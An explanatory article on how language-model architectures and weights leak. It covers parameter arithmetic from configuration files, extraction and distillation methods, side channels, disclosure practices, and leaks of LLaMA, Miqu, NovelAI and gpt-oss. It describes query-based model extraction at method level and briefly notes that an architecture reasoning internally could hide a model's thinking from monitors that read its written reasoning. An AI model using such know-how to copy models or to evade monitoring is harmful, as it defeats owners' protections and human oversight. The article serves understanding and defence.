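# How model architectures and weights leak, and what the leaks contribute to model theft

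## What can leak from a model, and what counts as theft

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error and shifting each value a little to reduce it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. They are expensive to train, and many companies sell access to a model while keeping the model itself secret. Parts of these secret models still leak through papers, mistakes, insiders, the models' own answers and the physical behaviour of the machines that run them.

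Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of weights (a matrix), adds further weights called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. In a language model, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The vector that passes from one layer to the next has the same length throughout, called the hidden dimension, or width. The model then produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities, and some services return the logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, along with the text.

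The architecture is the design of the network: its type, the number and kind of its layers, their widths and how they connect. Developers ship a model with a configuration file, a short text file that describes the architecture. The weights take up far more space. On the page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, one folder holds a 377-byte configuration file and seven weight files, the first of which is 10.5 GB. OpenAI also provides a longer, 2.09 kB configuration file there.

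An architecture without trained weights cannot produce useful text. A programmer can build the network from the configuration file, but its matrices must be filled with numbers, and random numbers produce random text. Useful values come only from training, which for this model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The weights and the architecture together are enough to run the model. Weight files also reveal most of the architecture, since they normally record the name and shape of each matrix.

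### From a few lines of configuration to a 60.8 GiB file

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone may download the weights, regardless of what the company publishes about its data or code. Because the details are public, the model is good for checking how much an architecture reveals.

The model card lists 36 layers, a width of 2,880, 128 experts per layer and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The experts are parallel sub-networks. In each layer, a small router scores all 128 for each token and sends the token to the best four, an architecture called a mixture of experts. Each layer also has an attention block, through which a token draws on the tokens before it. The card lists 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, each of dimension 64, so the attention matrices have 4,096 columns for queries, 512 for keys, 512 for values and 4,096 for the output,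 for a total of 9,216.

Those figures are almost enough to count the parameters, but the inner width of an expert is missing. OpenAI used SwiGLU experts, which have three matrices each. If the inner width equals the model's width, 2,880, each expert holds 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 weights, or about 24.9 million.

| Part | Calculation | Result (billions) | OpenAI's figure (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores | 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
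| Attention | 36 × 2,880 × 9,216 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Experts | 36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 | 114.66 | 114.71 |
| Total | | 116.78 | 116.83 |

The gap of 0.05 billion is about the size of the routers and biases, which the calculation leaves out. The match also confirms the guess about the experts. Dividing OpenAI's 114.71 billion by 36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880 gives 2,881, slightly above 2,880 because of the same omitted parameters. So a reader of the card can use the printed total to work out a dimension that OpenAI did not print. The reader can also work out how many parameters the model uses for each token. Four experts out of 128 come to 3.58 billion, attention adds 0.96 billion and the output table adds 0.58 billion, for a total of 5.12 billion, compared with 5.13 billion on the card.

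The file's size also depends on how many bits each weight takes up. OpenAI quantized the expert weights, meaning it stored them at reduced precision, with 4.25 bits per weight. The experts therefore take up 114.66 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8, or 60.9 billion bytes, which is 56.7 GiB (one GiB is 2³⁰ bytes). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, lists the attention, routers, embeddings and output layer as unquantized, in a 16-bit format. At two bytes each, these remaining 2.17 billion parameters add 4.0 GiB. The total is 60.8 GiB, which matches the card's figure. If OpenAI had kept every weight at 16 bits, the same architecture would have filled about 218 GiB. Someone who learns a file's size therefore cannot tell how many parameters it holds without also knowing the format.

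This arithmetic gives the number of weights but not their values. The configuration also leaves out the training method and the training data, which the card describes only in outline. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes the weights but normally not the architecture. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b internally to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and never released them. Their configuration would presumably look the same as the public model's, though they would behave very differently. Even the name of a component may not fully specify its design. OpenAI calls its version of SwiGLU "unconventional", with clamping and a residual connection, so someone who built the standard version would get a slightly different network.

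### Four degrees of leakage

It helps to sort leaks by how much of the model they expose.

1. The type of architecture. An outsider learns, say, that a model is a mixture of experts. This narrows the guesses about cost and design but fixes no dimension.
2. The full dimensions, as in a configuration file. A rival can now build an empty network of the same shape and work out its memory needs and its cost per token.
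3. Part of the weights. The output table of gpt-oss-120b, for example, holds 0.58 billion numbers, half a percent of the total. Nobody can run the model on that, but these are real trained values.
4. The whole file. Its holder can run the model, alter it and inspect it, and no longer needs the owner's service.

Security researchers sort attackers in a similar way, by what they know. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of model stealing, defines black-box access as seeing only the model's outputs, white-box access as knowing its architecture and parameters, and grey-box access as anything in between. On these definitions, an attacker without any leak has black-box access, the first three degrees of leakage give grey-box access, and the whole file gives white-box access. Grey-box is therefore a wide category, which includes both a person who has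 heard a rumour about the number of layers and a person who holds half the weights.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) also requires access to the training data for white-box access. One of its examples of grey-box access is an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data. By that wording, most people who download gpt-oss-120b have only grey-box access to it. For questions of copying, the definition that leaves out the data is more useful, because a copy runs without the data. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that an attacker with white-box access has no reason to steal the model, although the attacker may still try to work out the settings used in training.

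Black-box access also varies in how much the service returns. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish between services that return only the most likely label, that label with a confidence score, the scores of the top few labels, all the scores, or the raw logits. The more the service returns, the more an attacker can generally do with each query.

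### Disclosure, leak and theft

The same configuration file can become public through lawful disclosure, an accidental leak or theft. In a lawful disclosure, the owner publishes it on purpose. OpenAI did this when it released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits reuse and modification. OpenAI notes that it cannot revoke access after a release. In an accidental leak, the owner, or someone who handles the model for the owner, exposes material by mistake. The gpt-oss configuration became visible before the official release. In a theft, someone deliberately takes the material or copies the model without permission.

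These categories concern permission and intent, and don't affect how useful the information is technically. Knowing that a model has 36 layers is equally useful whether OpenAI announces it or an employee passes it on.

The research literature uses "theft" and "stealing" more loosely, and the words are not legal findings. Oliynyk and colleagues treat "model stealing" and "model extraction" as synonyms. Jagielski and colleagues use "theft" for a motive, where the attacker wants the economic value of the model without paying for its development. They contrast it with reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a copy to prepare another attack, such as finding inputs that fool the original. Neither paper settles whether a given copy breaks a contract or a law, which depends on the terms of service and the country. An attacker might also want only part of a model, such as a novel architecture for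 building a better model for a different task, and in that case a leak of the second degree is enough to complete the theft.

### Three ways to a copy, and three aims

The most direct way to copy a model is to take its file by breaking into a server, bribing an insider or downloading one that was uploaded by mistake. This gives an exact copy.

Model extraction builds a copy of a model from its answers to chosen queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines it as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries. The limit matters because services charge for queries and may cap them. Some extraction methods solve a system of equations for the weights. An attacker using them must already know the architecture, because it determines the equations. Other methods train a new network on the answers.

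Distillation also trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than its top answer. Jagielski and colleagues give the standard method, which raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales them to sum to 1. A temperature of 2 turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so the second answer has more influence on the student's training. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a stronger form, in which the student imitates the teacher at every layer, which requires access to the teacher's internals.

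Companies commonly use distillation for a legitimate purpose, such as turning their own large models into cheaper ones. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI describes both gpt-oss models as products of large-scale distillation. Distillation overlaps with extraction when a company uses the same technique to train on a rival's answers against the rival's wishes. The goal of extraction is to reproduce a particular model, while the goal of distillation is to produce a capable student, which may have a different architecture and other sources of training data.

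Side channels can assist any of these routes. A side channel is information revealed by how a computation runs, such as its timing, memory use, power draw or emissions. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes side-channel attacks separately from query attacks because they exploit the machine instead of the model's answers. One protection is an enclave, a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. A model's owner who suspects a copy exists can look for a fingerprint, a property of the weights or answers that identifies a model or its descendants.

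How good does a copy have to be? Jagielski and colleagues set out three aims, from the hardest to the easiest:

- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input.
- Fidelity: the copy agrees with the original as often as possible on inputs of a chosen kind, including where the original is wrong.
- Task accuracy: the copy gives the correct answer as often as possible, whatever the original would have answered.

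Suppose the original labels 90 of 100 images correctly. A copy with perfect fidelity on those images gets the same 90 right and makes the same 10 mistakes. Another copy might also get 90 right but fail on 10 different images. It is as accurate as the original but agrees with it on only 80 images. A thief who wants a free product would be happy with either copy, but an attacker doing reconnaissance needs the first, because a weakness found in the copy is useful only if the original shares it.

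The list omits an exact copy of the weights, because input and output alone cannot identify one. For example, many networks use the non-linear function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, doubling the weights and bias that feed one neuron, a single unit in a layer, and halving the weights that carry its output onwards leaves every answer the same. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the answers either. Many different files therefore behave identically, and an extractor can at best recover one of them.

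Even a functionally equivalent copy can be infeasible to extract. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero for almost every input, so an attacker has to search for the rare inputs that return anything else. For a network of width 3k whose inputs can each take p values, the search takes on the order of pᵏ queries, or roughly 10²⁴ for 8-bit image pixels (p = 256) and a width of only 30. They also prove that testing whether two networks are equivalent, given the weights of both, is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The theorem applies only to this test, although NIST reports it as a proof that extraction is NP-hard.

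Both proofs concern worst cases constructed to be difficult, and real networks may be far easier to copy. The proofs do show that an efficient attack has to assume something about its target to produce a functionally equivalent copy. The attack that Jagielski and colleagues then built assumes three facts about the architecture (a single hidden layer, ReLU activations, and a hidden layer narrower than the input), as well as access to high-precision logits.

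## Architecture details disclosed in papers and technical reports

An attacker can sometimes look up how many layers a model has or how wide they are. Developers of language models used to publish these details in the papers that announced their models, and some still do. Others have stopped, so outsiders have estimated the missing details, and the estimates vary widely in quality.

### From GPT-3's table to GPT-4's silence

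*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, lists the dimensions of eight models in a table, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The table gives each model's number of layers, hidden dimension, number of attention heads and head dimension, along with two training settings. The largest model has 96 layers, a hidden dimension of 12,288 and 96 heads of dimension 128.

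A reader can check these numbers against each other. In a standard design of this type, each layer holds about 12d² weights, where d is the hidden dimension, with 4d² in the attention block and 8d² in the block that follows it. The largest model's 96 layers would therefore hold about 96 × 12 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion, weights, which is close to the printed total of 175.0 billion. The table's hidden dimension of 5,140 for the 13-billion-parameter model seems to be a misprint, because 40 heads of dimension 128 make 5,120.

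OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, but other developers could build networks of the same shape from the paper describing it. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) presents four models, the largest of which has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the same as one of the GPT-3 models. It has 7.5 billion parameters, compared with the GPT-3 model's 6.7 billion, because its vocabulary is larger. *mGPT* (2022) combines GPT-3's description with public code for the older GPT-2. Its developers still had to do the training themselves, which for their 13-billion-parameter model took 22 days on 512 Nvidia V100 chips, or about 270,000 chip-hours.

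OpenAI published the dimensions of GPT-3 but not those of GPT-4, which it released three years later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. The report gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", the hardware, the amount of computation or the training method. OpenAI cites competition and safety as its reasons but doesn't argue for either. It also says it plans to give more technical details to outside parties who can advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

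The GPT-4 Technical Report describes how OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's error by fitting the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c to smaller models, where L is the prediction error and C is the amount of computation used in training. The report's graph of these results sets GPT-4's computation to 1, so it shows how much less computation the smaller models used, but not the absolute amounts that could help readers estimate GPT-4's size.

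*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared the same month as the GPT-4 technical report, used the report's graph and older scaling laws to estimate that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters. A model of that size would have needed some 28 trillion tokens of training text, about 60 times what was available for GPT-3. The paper judged this implausible and guessed that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts. Later accounts also describe a mixture of experts, but put the size at around a tenth of the 17 trillion estimate.

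### What the system cards of 2026 contain

Developers now usually launch a model with a system card, a document about its abilities, risks and safeguards. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits the GPT-4 report with setting this style, which combines benchmark results, safety disclosures and admitted limitations. The cards can be very long, but they mostly cover how a model behaves, with little on how it is built.

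Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 is typical. It says the company trained the model on a proprietary mix of public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. Later cards have added little. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training section of the November card and those of its predecessors.

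According to the cards, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement. Someone who copies the public model through its answers is therefore copying the same network that the restricted model uses, at least where the safeguards don't interfere. Knowing that the weights are shared doesn't reveal any of the network's dimensions.

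Vendors give customers many other specifications. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) covers eight closed models that four companies released that month. For Fable 5.2, it gives the vendor's price, maximum input and output lengths, and earliest retirement date, which aren't enough for a rival to reconstruct the network.

The same company may disclose architecture details for one model and withhold them for another. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 30 layers. Attention covers only a sliding window of nearby tokens in 25 of them and the whole text in the other five. Each layer selects eight experts from a pool of 128 and adds one that every token uses. Google's 2025 technical report on its closed Gemini 2.5 models says that they are sparse mixtures of experts but doesn't give the number of layers or experts.

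### What the transparency index measured

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 across 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. This third edition was still current in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

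The average score fell partly because the method changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and adapted the rest from earlier versions, often with stricter criteria. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so roughly half of the drop comes from the change in companies. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

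For architecture, the relevant part is a group of four questions called "model information". They ask whether the company discloses

- all the basic properties, including size, components and architecture;
- a detailed description of the architecture;
- the models from which this one derives, such as a teacher used in distillation;
- the time and computation that the model needs to answer a specified task on specified hardware.

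Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four questions. Five companies passed the second question. Wan and colleagues don't name them in the text, but given the scores, they can only be AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, the five companies in the index with open-weight flagship models. None of the eight closed developers published a detailed architecture, and only one of them, Writer, which sells to businesses, disclosed even the basic properties.

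The companies that describe their architecture are the ones that have already revealed it by releasing their weights. A company can still score zero after disclosing some details. Google names the type of architecture for Gemini 2.5, for example, but earns nothing on the first question because credit requires disclosing all the basic properties. The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, so it can't show whether anything changed in 2026.

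### Sizes printed by third parties

When developers don't disclose a model's size, figures from other sources circulate. In October 2023, a group at Microsoft published *CodeFusion*, a paper about a small model that writes code. A table comparing this model with others listed gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters. Many readers took this for a leak because Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and hosted OpenAI's models on its servers. The figure would have made gpt-3.5-turbo about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

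The authors soon withdrew the paper. In the withdrawal notice, they wrote that they had taken the number from a Forbes article without citing it and had no direct knowledge of the true figure. The 20 billion figure may still be right, but there is no longer a reason to give it more weight than any other number in the press.

*MEDEC* (2024), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, tests how well language models find errors in clinical notes. It lists about 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini, 300 billion for o1-preview and 175 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. News sites again reported a leak, although the paper says that most of the figures are estimates and that the developers have not disclosed several of the sizes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed them. The paper's medical results don't depend on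 the sizes, so the researchers had little reason to check them.

In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported, from unnamed sources, that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters. That June the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that it consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each. A month later SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account, which described a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which handle any given token. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, mentioned an OpenAI model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in a March 2024 keynote. He was in a good position to know, because Nvidia supplies the chips, but he didn't name the model. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these accounts.

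These sources agree fairly well, but they may not be independent. The 1.76 trillion figure in *MEDEC* is exactly eight times 220 billion, so it is probably Hotz's number repeated. GPT-4 probably was a mixture of experts with well over a trillion parameters, since many people with different contacts have repeated that claim. The number of layers and the size of the experts come from one firm's anonymous sources, so an attacker who built a copy from them would risk getting the architecture wrong.

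A parameter count is much less useful than a table of dimensions, because many different networks can have the same total. Estimates that researchers make by querying a model differ from disclosed figures because anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement.

### What a full paper makes possible

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024. The report gives the model's dimensions and explains why its unusual parts work.

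The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report discloses the design of the model's attention block. When a language model generates text, it normally stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each attention head and each earlier token, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads of dimension 128, so this would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek instead trained the model to compress the keys and values into one vector of 512 numbers, from which it can recover what each head needs, and to store 64 more numbers that record the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer, so the model needs far less memory to handle long texts.

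In DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, most layers have 256 small experts. The router picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which wastes the rest. The usual remedy adds a penalty to the training objective, but this can make the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router picks. During training, the system lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

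Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 seven months later. Its technical report describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's and compares the two.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Hidden dimension | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Experts to choose from, per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
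| Experts that every token uses | 1 | 1 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |

Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, or 44.0 million weights in total. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with 257 experts each, for 656 billion expert weights. Kimi K2 has 60 layers with 385 experts each, for 1,017 billion. Nearly all of Kimi K2's additional weights therefore come from having more experts of the same size.

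Moonshot could concentrate its experiments on the few settings it wanted to change. For example, it found that doubling the attention heads from 64 to 128 would reduce the prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2% but require 83% more computation for a text of 128,000 tokens, so it kept 64. It then trained its weights from scratch on 15.5 trillion tokens, using its own version of the training algorithm.

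Moonshot lawfully reused a design that DeepSeek had published for others to use, and openly credited the source. The case shows that a design has value without the weights, because it spares a competent team many expensive experiments. The evidence is imperfect because DeepSeek had also released V3's weights, which Moonshot could have studied. The models built on GPT-3's table avoid this problem, although they were less ambitious.

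### The argument over publishing

The scientific argument for publishing architecture details is that others can reproduce a result only if they know what was built. Wan and colleagues add that the field has moved away from the plain Transformer, so researchers now learn less about a model from the label "Transformer".

Buyers also have a practical interest in disclosure. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index, notes that a customer who can't see the architecture or the training process has to judge a product by its observed performance and any documentation the vendor provides. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, argues that poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the model.

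There is also a safety argument for disclosing architecture in particular. Many researchers hope to catch dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which works only if the model has to write its reasoning down. A different architecture could let it carry long calculations forward internally, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a developer had switched to one.

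The commercial argument for secrecy is that a developer that pays for thousands of experiments doesn't want rivals to get the results for free. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was at that point a more important reason than safety for withholding details about GPT-4, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, because very powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away.

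The argument that disclosure enables misuse is much stronger for weights than for architecture, because a criminal can't use a design without a training budget and a skilled team. Governments and large companies have both, and a better design could help them build a more capable model sooner. People who worry about a race between such actors have a reasonable case for secrecy, but it depends on secrecy slowing the others down.

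There is some evidence that keeping architectures secret doesn't slow competitors much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. It cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI and adds its own of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The closed developers keep their data, training methods and architecture secret, and often have more chips. If all these advantages together give them a lead of about four months, secrecy about architecture alone is unlikely to give them a longer one.

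The figure may understate the delay that secrecy causes. Open developers may be catching up by distilling the closed models' answers, which would hide some of that delay. Closed developers may also hold a finished model back for months, so the gap between release dates can be smaller than the gap in knowledge. Still, the history of GPT-4 supports the same conclusion. In the month of its release, outsiders guessed that it was a mixture of experts, partly because Google had already published such a design, the Switch Transformer. OpenAI could still conceal the model's dimensions.

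Developers of open models guard their data more closely than their architecture. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This suggests that developers consider the data the more valuable secret, although fear of copyright claims could also explain it.

### What EU law requires, and who gets to see it

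The EU AI Act requires developers to document a model's architecture but not to publish it. Article 53, which *MÖVE* identifies as the core transparency duty for general-purpose models, sets different rules depending on who will read the documentation.

| Reader | What the developer must provide | Does it include the architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including design choices, the training process, computation and energy use | Yes, with the number of parameters |
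| Companies that build the model into their own products | Information about the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | Yes, with the number of parameters |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training | No |

A developer doesn't have to prepare the first two sets of documents if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption doesn't apply to models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk, which include the most capable ones.

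The Act protects trade secrets and binds the authorities to confidentiality, so a rival can't get a closed model's dimensions by asking the AI Office. But the law also means that more organizations, including business customers, hold a written description of the architecture, and it could leak from any of them.

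## Model files that escaped: leaked downloads, mistaken uploads and files inside apps

A rival with even a complete description of a model still has to train the weights. Several developers have lost control of the weights themselves, or of a configuration file they hadn't yet meant to publish. Some of these files leaked through people who had permission to hold them, others through a break-in or a premature upload. Companies also put model files on customers' phones, where anyone with some skill can look for them.

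### Copies passed on by people with access

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the models and a paper on their architecture, but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan that let people download the weights from other users. This was a week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

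The leak added only the weights, because Meta had already disclosed the design. The four models have 117.4 billion parameters in total, which take up about 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Meta's paper reports that training the largest took about a million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, and anyone with the torrent could download the trained model. The models were strong for their time. Meta found that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which is 13 times larger, on most benchmarks.

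Vice's *Facebook's powerful large language model leaks online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta's takedown requests left little doubt that the files were real. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies, which it called "unauthorized distribution", and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March it sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, and GitHub removed the script the next day. In June US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of a leak.

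Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which quantized the smaller LLaMA models so they could run on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, and called the result Alpaca. To avoid handing out Meta's weights, they later published only the difference between each Alpaca weight and the matching LLaMA weight. A user who already had LLaMA could add these differences to its weights to get Alpaca.

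It is unclear how much of this work depended on the leak, since academics could apply to Meta for the weights. The leak probably mattered more to hobbyists, who mostly couldn't. The licence gave companies good reason to avoid the leaked files. In April 2023 the start-up Together AI began to rebuild LLaMA's training data from the description in the paper, so that others could train a similar model without Meta's restrictions. Meta released Llama 2 that July on terms that allowed most commercial uses, and few people needed the leaked version after that.

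A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024. VentureBeat reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face around 28 January, and that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to its Hugging Face page, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed the name stood for "Mistral quantized". The model scored close to GPT-4, then the strongest model by most measures, on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.

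Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, and finished the main training the day it released its first public model, in September 2023. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the copy, though Mensch didn't say so.

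Mistral appeared to have no plans to get the files removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch instead commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral had reason to be relaxed, because it said it had made good progress since, and a month later it released a stronger model, Mistral Large.

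The leaker had posted only quantized files, with about five bits per weight in the most precise version. These files were enough to run the model but inconvenient for further training. Other users soon published a converted version that ordinary training software could read. They called it unquantized, which is misleading because conversion can't restore the digits that quantization removed. If an original weight was 0.1234 and the quantized file holds 0.12, the converted file holds 0.1200. The converted model therefore behaves much like the quantized one. Hobbyists fine-tuned it, and one made a 120-billion-parameter model by repeating blocks of miqu's layers.

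Meta and Mistral had given complete, working files to outsiders, so neither leak required an attack on the companies' own computers. Each company was relying on everyone with access to a copy not to share it.

### The break-in at NovelAI

NovelAI sells a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022, a few days after it launched its picture generator, an intruder got into the company's code repositories. The stolen files soon circulated on 4chan as a torrent.

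NovelAI confirmed the breach and said the leak contained proprietary software and source code. The encyclopedia article mirrored at iiab.live mentions only source code. A takedown notice to GitHub is better evidence that the weights leaked too. In it, Anlatan, which owns NovelAI, says it has caught the same user a second time distributing "our model and development code".

The picture generator was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI had published that August, so most of the architecture was public before the breach. The leaked files added NovelAI's fine-tuned weights, its own code and several hypernetworks, which are small add-on networks that change the style of the pictures.

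The public architecture made the stolen weights easier to use. Software for Stable Diffusion could already load a model with that architecture, and within days the developer of the most popular free interface added support for hypernetworks. Stability AI removed him from its community server over the change. Hobbyists also merged the leaked weights with those of other Stable Diffusion models. The simplest kind of merge averages each pair of corresponding weights, which works only if the two networks have the same architecture and their weights have a common origin. People then merged the merged models again, usually without recording which models they had used, so nobody can say with confidence how many later anime models contain some of NovelAI's work.

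### A configuration file seen too early

In August 2025, a few days before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, developers noticed Hugging Face repositories with "gpt-oss" in their names. OpenAI staff were members of the accounts that held them. The repositories soon disappeared, but TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes screenshots and a configuration file that developers had saved. The file specified a mixture of experts with 128 experts, four of them active, a large vocabulary and sliding-window attention.

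TAO Daily was right to still treat the story as a rumour, because anyone can type out a plausible configuration file and nobody had weights to test it against. The staff accounts made it more credible, and the release on 5 August confirmed it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the same numbers of experts as the leak.

OpenAI used the leak in a demonstration on the same page. A user tells the model that details about it have leaked and asks how many experts it has per layer. The model calls its browsing tool 28 times, finds an article with the leaked figures and gives the correct answer.

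There is no record of anyone building anything important on the leaked file, and they would have had only a few days to do it before OpenAI released the same configuration with the weights. A closed model's leaked configuration file would stay useful for much longer, and would spare rivals calculations like the one for the gpt-oss experts.

### Why a leaked file cannot be recalled

An exact copy of a weight file works as well as the original. It runs without contacting the owner's servers, so the owner cannot disable it the way a company can cancel a leaked password. The owner also cannot correct the copy after discovering, for example, that the model gives dangerous advice.

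File-sharing networks make removal harder still. BitTorrent, which people used to spread LLaMA, cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on to others. No central server holds the file. A BitTorrent link contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so a downloader can check that pieces from strangers are genuine. Meta and Anlatan couldn't remove the shared copies, so they tried to remove the means of finding them. Meta's notice to GitHub concerned a script that fetched LLaMA, and Anlatan's concerned repositories that provided "links and means" of access.

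A hosting site could hash every upload and reject exact copies of known leaks. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and quantization, fine-tuning and merging change nearly all the weights. Recognizing an altered copy requires a fingerprint that survives such changes.

Leaked source code is just as hard to contain. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, the company had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub. By then one programmer had used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed online.

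The law gives owners some help. Under US copyright law, a hosting site can avoid liability by promptly removing material after a notice, so most sites comply without a court order. Their compliance doesn't settle whether copyright covers weights, which is uncertain because copyright protects human expression and an algorithm sets the weights. An owner can also sue the thief for taking a trade secret, but has a weaker case against anyone else once the secret has spread widely online.

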